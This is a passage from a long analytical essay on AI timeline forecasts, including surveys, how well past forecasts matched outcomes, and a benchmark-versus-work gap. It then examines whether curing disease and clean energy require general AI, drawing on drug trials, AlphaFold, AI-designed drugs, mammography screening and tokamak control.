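These figures imply a 60 percent chance of no AGI by 2050. In two-thirds of those cases AGI arrives later in the century, perhaps after slow but steady progress or after a long stall and a breakthrough. The remaining third includes technical failure, wars and other catastrophes, and deliberate restraint. Restraint is a real possibility. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

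LEAP's definition of AGI is also strict. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. An AI that could do every desk job wouldn't qualify if it cost ten times as much as a person. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as the economy changes.

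The panel's answers therefore imply that a stall lasting until 2050 is at most 60 percent likely, and that one lasting the rest of the century is at most 20 percent likely. Both could be much less likely.

### Every task and every job

AI Impacts runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, in aggregate, they gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. These figures assume that science continues without major disruption, so unlike LEAP's, they exclude the possibility of a devastating war. In the survey a year earlier, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2060.

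The same survey's median date for automating all occupations is 2116, 69 years after its median for automating all tasks. Adoption shouldn't explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues read the question as including it. AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Since jobs consist of tasks, that point should come no later than the automation of all tasks.

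Different respondents answered the two questions, so few contradicted themselves. The group asked about occupations also had to consider particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's working day may find full automation harder to imagine than someone asked about "tasks" in the abstract. Question format matters too. Some respondents gave the chance of success by a certain year, while others gave the year in which success would reach a certain chance. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

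AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives the two questions equal weight and reports a range instead of a single median. It puts the chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. This range doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half gave chances anywhere from 1 to 60 percent.

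AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in its next round, which it ran in December 2024 and published in 2026. Their median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That was slightly later than in the 2023 round, for which VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported a median of 27 years away, or about 2050. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after the December 2024 survey.

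### Forecasters who expect AGI sooner

People who forecast AI as a job or a serious hobby tend to give earlier dates than published researchers do. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has fallen from about 50 years to about five. Counting from 2025, that gives a date of roughly 2030, even for questions that require robotics. But Metaculus resolves its questions with a fixed list of tests, which in the harder version includes assembling a model car. A system could pass all of them and still be unable to learn an ordinary job.

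The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and published a simple calculation that shows where such dates come from.

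Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, which adds one programmer's worth of work for each programmer. He assumes that this added work doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast, which means an added 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. These take 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. If AI makes programmers only 4 percent faster today, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

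A 25-fold disagreement about the present benefit therefore moves the date by only two years. The date depends much more on whether the doubling continues. If the benefit levelled off when programmers were five times as fast, the automated coder would never arrive, so this calculation doesn't measure how likely a stall is.

One of Kokotajlo's colleagues lowers the probabilities from the project's full model to allow for unknown problems, and gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. These figures imply an annual chance of about 24 percent until 2030 and 13 percent after that, a drop consistent with Todd's argument about scarce compute. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the remaining 20 percent is closer to a measure of technical failure than anything in LEAP's answers. However, it still includes cases where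 the automated coder merely arrives late, such as in 2037, and it leaves out futures in which AI masters programming and then stalls before it becomes general.

Such forecasts can change quickly. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecasts for autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. Ten months later, Croxton reported that some experts thought superintelligence might come in 2027. Kokotajlo now also expects it in 2027.

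Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, a much harder target than an automated coder. Patel also reports that Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
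| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | AI passes a fixed list of tests | about 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

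Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended this year's *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade the prediction without a definition. But Benaich does grade his own forecasts. Of last year's ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

### Questions about a plateau

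None of these surveys asked directly whether AI will level off below human ability. The AAAI survey asked only whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, so someone who expected a new approach to succeed soon could have answered no.

LEAP came closest to asking about a stall when it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, they expected 28 percent to choose the slow scenario and 23 percent the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, but a person who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it slow. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

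Another objection is that the slow scenario is not very slow. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes it as AGI or nearly AGI. That seems exaggerated, because the scenario's factory robots do repetitive work that takes little adaptability. But none of the scenarios describes AI that stops improving. Someone who expected a plateau in 2027 would have had to choose "slow" along with everyone who expected modest, continuing progress, so we can learn very little about a stall from the 28 percent.

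### How the forecasts did

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He has long argued that AGI could come by 2030, so his choice of questions may favour people who expected fast progress. He also counts his own mistakes, most of which were in the other direction.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
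| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a hard programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by end of 2026 | about 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
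| Solving a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | no large effect yet |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but he did not expect a score near 97 percent until 2030. He attributes the early misses partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the recent speedup from reasoning models would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old rate of progress and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but it looks smaller because it adds only two points.

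LEAP's forecasts of time horizons fell behind before the spring survey closed. When it opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecast for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for September is roughly right, models passed eight hours within months of the survey.

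Professionals who follow the trend closely were also too cautious. Cotra predicted in mid-January that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, this already looked clearly too low, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

In mathematics the forecasts were even further off. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave only a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

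An older tournament shows a similar pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute 2025). AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

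Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that the world will change less than people expect. This assumption works for elections and wars, but it makes their forecasts worse when a quantity doubles several times a year. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. The superforecasters also now expect AGI slightly sooner than they did before.

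### Forecasts that were right or too optimistic

Not everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades an online survey that asked people around the end of 2024 to predict benchmark scores a year later. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The median was too low for tests of cybersecurity and computer use. It was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the forecast was 88 percent and the result was 80.9. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same people underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

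Forecasting was easier for these people because they were looking only one year ahead and were probably following AI more closely than the average published researcher. Their results suggest that short-term progress is fairly predictable for anyone who takes the current trend seriously.

Even so, some bold forecasts failed. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as no, though models passed that score within the next nine months.

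Forecasters have been most accurate about the economy, where most expected little change. Todd, like most of the others, predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), although some industry leaders predict mass unemployment. Tetlock and co-authors (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual US economic growth of only 2.5 percent, about half a percentage point above the usual official forecasts.

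These forecasts are consistent with each other if AI's useful work lags well behind its ability. But respondents may also be underestimating what AI will do to the economy, as they underestimated what it would do in mathematics. The economic forecasts have been easy to get right so far, because the economy behaves normally in most years.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI companies have a reason to promise that AGI will arrive soon, because they need investors to pay for chips. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which have been settled. Only one of the five came true, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman was wrong that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was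 wrong that AI would write 90 percent of code.

But the list is short, and its compilers pick the boldest predictions, which are especially likely to fail. In Todd's larger comparison, company leaders look more accurate than superforecasters or AI researchers. He finds that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this pattern at Anthropic, where Claude was writing 80 percent of the code in 2026. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for forecasts of several years, and a leader who says AGI is three years away might be wrong by much more than a factor of three.

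Another missed forecast in the ledger matters more to the question of a stall. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. He was roughly right about reading scans, and AI did become very good at many kinds. But he was wrong about the job as a whole. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and hospitals still employ them.

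Selection affects the experts as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may be better informed. They may also have joined because they already expected AGI soon, and many own shares that would be worth more if it came. Academics have a milder bias of their own, since university research would be less useful if scaling were enough to reach AGI.

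Surveys can only partly correct for this. About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, according to its *FAQ*. Most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but people who find the subject silly may have been less likely to reply, whatever group they belonged to. Selection also can't explain a disagreement that Sarma and colleagues describe, in which people with similar training, working in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

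### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmarks, which are easier than the work they represent. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR study of code that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of that code. By their standards, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8.

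Progress also looks slower when workers judge it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

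This is steady progress across many kinds of work, with no sign of a stall. But the work only has to be of "minimally sufficient quality", and the tasks are limited to those a language model can attempt from a written description. Even a 90 percent success rate on separate tasks would not show whether AI could do the whole job. Forecasters who looked only at benchmarks in 2025 would have underestimated the next year's scores and might also have overestimated the models' usefulness.

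### Do the misses make a stall less likely?

Fast recent progress should lower estimates of the chance of a stall, but by how much depends on when the stall was expected to begin. To use invented numbers, suppose that in early 2025 someone saw a 30 percent chance that AI would stall below human level. They also thought that, if no stall was coming, progress as fast as that of the next 18 months was 50 percent likely. If they expected any stall to begin by 2026, they might have given such fast progress only a 5 percent chance in the case where AI stalls. After seeing it, they should cut their estimate of a stall from 30 percent to about 4 percent. But if they expected any stall to begin in the 2030s, they would have thought fast progress before then almost as likely as without a stall, say 45 percent. Their estimate should then fall only to about 28 percent.

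FrontierMath scores, programming scores and time horizons also all rose faster than expected for largely the same reason, which is that reinforcement learning and long reasoning worked better than expected. These misses are therefore closer to one surprise than to several independent ones.

Correcting every forecast by the size of the error in mathematics would be a mistake. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were off by about 28 years on when AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics. Making the 2023 survey's date for "every task" earlier by the same amount would give 2019, which has already passed. The researchers were most wrong about the order of events. They expected AI to take decades to solve these problems, but it did so before it could do many ordinary jobs.

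Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking accuracy, and none of the long-range forecasts of AGI has come due. Erdil's predictions for 2027 will provide a slightly better test than another benchmark score, because a system that could beat any game on Steam would have to handle thousands of games, some of which take a person more than a hundred hours to finish, and which differ from one another far more than the small puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 do.

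## Whether curing disease and supplying clean energy require general AI

How much harm a delay in AGI would do depends on what the world needs it for. AI developers promise cures more often than anything else, and clean energy nearly as often. If human scientists with specialized tools can deliver both, a stall would mean a longer wait, but if only general AI can, many people who are ill now would never get the treatment they need.

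### Amodei's argument

Amodei makes the fullest case for rapid cures in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He avoids the term AGI and instead describes "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and work on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body but can direct laboratory robots or people. Millions of copies run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is a higher standard than matching people across most mental work. If Patel is right about GPT-6's video editing, GPT-6 doesn't meet it, because Amodei's list of abilities includes making videos better than the most capable people do.

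From there, Amodei gets to the end of most disease in five steps:

1. A few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene editor CRISPR.
2. Talent is the main limit on how many of these discoveries people make.
3. Powerful AI would supply enough talent to make them at least ten times as often.
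4. Slow experiments and clinical trials would not cancel the gain.
5. The treatments would reach patients, because medicines usually do once they exist.

Five to ten years of progress at ten times the usual rate would equal 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress. Amodei expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more.

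Amodei bases his cancer forecast partly on the existing trend, noting that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A hundred years at that rate would reduce them by 87 percent (0.98^100 is about 0.13), so even a century of progress in a decade would fall somewhat short of the forecast 95 percent. Part of the past decline also came from people quitting smoking, which better laboratories can't speed up.

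Amodei's evidence for the step about talent is that the same few researchers often make several big discoveries, and that many discoveries could have come sooner. For example, he notes that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Some of those years were spent collecting data, which weakens the example. Nobody published the link between CRISPR and immunity until 2005, when researchers matched parts of the CRISPR sequences to viruses in databases that had only recently grown large enough.

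Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, for example, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Because of these limits, he forecasts a tenfold speed-up and is very sceptical of a hundredfold one. He thinks intelligence gets around most of them over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals.

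Amodei's essay argues that powerful AI would be enough to cure most diseases. It doesn't argue that powerful AI is necessary, though people often read it that way. Part of his evidence is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which he calls "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

### What company leaders promise now

Amodei made a similar forecast to investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports that he expects cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. In the essay, he had counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI. Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) reports that the German politician and epidemiologist Karl Lauterbach and other doctors called the timeline impossible.

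Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has similar hopes. According to the introduction to a June interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026), he believes AI will help cure every disease within a decade. In a February interview with Fortune (2026), he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and releases energy without carbon emissions. In a conversation transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis called fusion the "holy grail" but added that solar power, which uses "the fusion reactor in the sky", is also very promising.

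According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman has written that AI might work out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of computing. Transformer also quotes Amodei's admission that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world."

### If discovery took no time

Before a drug can go on sale, its developer has to test it on people in three phases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Phase I checks safety in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years and the median time for clinical development at 8.3 years.

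Suppose a drug takes 12 years, 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. The table shows what happens if AI cuts discovery time to zero. Its third row uses an estimate, cited by OpenAI, that AI could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20 percent. The last row uses Amodei's figure of about a year for a drug that works really well.

| What AI changes | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
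|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery takes no time | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Trials also shrink by a fifth | 0 | 6.4 years | 6.4 years | 1.9 |
| Trials take a year | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 12 |

An infinitely clever discoverer who can't change the trials gets a drug to patients only 1.5 times as fast.

This measures the wait for one drug, though, not how many drugs arrive. Suppose that AI makes discoveries at ten times the old rate from the day it appears, and that each discovery then spends eight years in trials. For the first eight years, patients get only what people had discovered before, which amounts to eight years of progress. In the last two years of the decade they get two years of AI's discoveries, worth twenty years at the old rate. The decade therefore brings 28 years of progress, which would make Amodei's forecast more than three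 times too high. With one-year trials it would bring 91, and the forecast would be roughly right.

Ten times as many drugs in trials would also need about ten times as many patients. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that slow enrolment delays up to 80 percent of trials. ICON, which runs trials for drug makers, is giving Claude to its 40,200 staff. That might well help, but Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), expects AI to handle statistics and regulatory documents while the costly work of setting up hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients stays much the same.

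### Smaller trials and earlier signals

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so only a huge study can show whether it does more good than harm.

A rule of thumb from statistics supports him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation between patients. A trial of a weak drug, with d = 0.2, needs about 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug that works four times as well needs about 25.

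Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme case. Among about 43,000 volunteers, 162 in the placebo group fell ill, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. Regulators could authorize the vaccine within five months of the start of the main trial because it worked so well and the virus spread so quickly.

For most diseases, it takes longer than that to learn whether a treatment works. The formula determines how many patients a trial needs, but not how long researchers have to follow them. Finding out whether a treatment keeps people in remission for five years takes five years. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, therefore rejects Amodei's suggestion that better drugs would bring trials down to a year. She argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that the biggest barriers are rarely a lack of intelligence, and in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026)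 she expects regulation and trials to hold medicine back more than ever as AI improves. One-year trials seem plausible for infections and for cancers that kill within months, but not for a pill that healthy 55-year-olds take to prevent dementia at 75.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes earlier. In the 1990s they established that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts the course of the disease, which let drug makers test treatments in months. But an improvement in an early measure doesn't always mean that patients benefit. In 2021 the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved an Alzheimer's drug because it removed protein plaques from the brain, although the evidence that it helped patients was contradictory. The manufacturer discontinued the drug three years later.

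AI might find better signals, but it would need records of both the early measurement and the eventual outcome, and the trials that produce those records take as long as before. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, adds that validating such a signal poses a commercial problem because the company that pays for it also helps its competitors.

Better prediction could also rescue drugs that would otherwise fail. Suppose a drug improves one patient in five by half a standard deviation and does nothing for the rest. Its average effect is only 0.1, so a trial would need 1,600 people in each group to detect it. If doctors could tell in advance who would respond, a trial of just those patients would need 64 in each group. Marcus thinks many failed drugs probably work for some people, but that biologists don't understand the body well enough to say which.

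Several companies now simulate drug trials before running them. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that Novartis lost $30 billion in market value in 2026 when its drug for a rare muscular dystrophy missed its goal in a late-stage trial, which suggests how much a good simulation could be worth. A simulation could spare patients and save money by stopping a bad drug early, but it could not prove that a drug works. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns regulators not to accept a model's prediction as if it were evidence from patients.

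### Choosing what to aim at

Most drugs that enter trials fail, and developing them faster doesn't help much if they act on the wrong target. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, divides the work into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and getting the drug to the right patients. AI has made the most visible progress on the second. Shaywitz reports that Koller worries AI is producing good drugs for the wrong targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 competing drugs.

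The historical record supports Koller's view. OpenAI's report lists an 800-fold improvement in one method of making new chemicals and a billion-fold improvement in reading DNA. Despite these gains in the early steps, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

Amodei could answer that nobody has yet sped up the thinking that connects those steps. He describes powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents new ways of measuring, not as a program that analyses existing data. This answers the objection that AI can only rearrange bad data, but a virtual biologist would still need to run the experiments. Koller says that people don't understand human biology well enough for even a very clever AI to find cures in what is already known, and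 that somebody has to measure more of that biology. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, also sees the choice of target as the constraint. Greka's proposed remedy, a model that predicts how human cells respond to anything that causes disease, could be narrow AI.

### AlphaFold and its successors

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a narrow system can transform a science. It starts with the sequence of building blocks in a protein and looks up similar proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues to predict where each atom goes. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

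According to a 2025 study cited by OpenAI, researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimentally measured structures than comparable colleagues. The tool seems to have helped the people who measure proteins choose what to measure and make sense of the results, rather than put them out of work.

Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well. Laboratories had spent fifty years building a public collection of measured structures, the right answer was a definite shape, and researchers could check a prediction against experiment. According to Transformer's article, no comparable collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases.

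AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug-like molecules. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, has gone further with a system called IsoDDE. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach, 2026) reports that IsoDDE doubled AlphaFold 3's score on hard tests. IsoDDE can also identify hidden pockets where a drug might bind, such as one on the protein cereblon that experimenters took 15 years to find. Isomorphic aimed to have its first drugs in human trials by late 2026.

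To become a medicine, a molecule that binds to its target must also reach the right tissue in a sufficient dose, avoid acting on other proteins, and help the patient. Shaywitz notes that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

### Drugs made with AI

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Some are nearing approval, depending on what counts as discovery by AI.

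| Treatment | What AI did | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs | Proposed the target and designed the molecule | First Phase III patient in September 2026 |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Helped physics simulations to design a molecule for a known target | Beat an approved drug in Phase III; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Intismeran, a personal melanoma vaccine | Picks the mutations in each patient's tumor to attack | Met its main goals in Phase III in 2026 |
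| VRG50635, for the nerve disease ALS | Identified the drug candidate | Failed to get past an early-stage trial |

Rentosertib is the purest example. In a Phase IIa trial, average lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the true benefit could be quite different.

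The melanoma vaccine may be the best result so far for patients, and it uses very narrow AI. For each patient, the manufacturer sequences the tumor and an algorithm ranks its mutations by how likely they are to provoke an immune response. The vaccine, given with an existing drug, then trains the immune system to target the chosen mutations. Primack and Rychlewski fairly describe this as choosing treatment for individuals rather than wholesale drug development, though the distinction matters little to a patient whose cancer does not return.

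According to industry figures for 2011 to 2020, 52 percent of drugs pass Phase I, 29 percent of the remainder pass Phase II, 58 percent of those pass Phase III and 91 percent of those pass regulatory review, so 7.9 percent of drugs entering trials reach patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that molecules from AI companies had success rates of 80 to 90 percent in Phase I and about 40 percent in Phase II. If those rates held and the later rates stayed the same, about 18 percent would reach patients, more than twice the current share.

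That would be a big improvement, but the Phase II figure came from only about ten drugs, and the study treats it as comparable to the industry's usual rate. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also warns that the Phase I advantage may not last in later tests. A drug can pass Phase I by being safe, but developers don't find out whether they chose the right target until Phase II. A review led by the chemist Andreas Bender, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

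### Reading mammograms

The evidence for specialized AI is stronger in diagnosis. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in The Lancet, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas for them.

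Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that turned up between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

Radiologists still looked at every scan and decided which women to call back. Other staff took the images, did the biopsies and treated the cancers. The trial doesn't show whether AI could do any of this alone, but a program that can only read mammograms helped find more cancers with much less work for specialists, who are in short supply.

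### Plasma and new materials

A fusion reactor has to keep plasma, a gas heated to more than 100 million degrees, away from its walls. In the most common design, the tokamak, magnets do this inside a doughnut-shaped chamber. The plasma can escape in a fraction of a second. Engineers traditionally design a separate set of controllers for each plasma shape.

Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these with a single neural network, described in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained the network in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma in the right place and shape. It then ran a real tokamak in Lausanne, reading about 90 sensors and setting the voltage on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas going at once. In 2024 Seo and colleagues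 used a similar method on a tokamak in San Diego. Their system forecast a dangerous type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma to avoid it.

These achievements advanced a necessary part of fusion, but people still had to build the simulator, choose the goals and run the machine, which held each plasma for only a couple of seconds. A power station also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to breed its own fuel, and equipment to turn the heat into electricity, all at a price customers will pay. ITER, the largest fusion project, doesn't plan to use full reactor fuel until 2039.

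Results in materials science are more mixed. Google DeepMind's GNoME, which Merchant and colleagues presented in 2023, alters known crystals to propose new ones and uses a neural network to predict which would be stable. Slower physics calculations check the best candidates, and the network learns from the results. GNoME found 2.2 million structures and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

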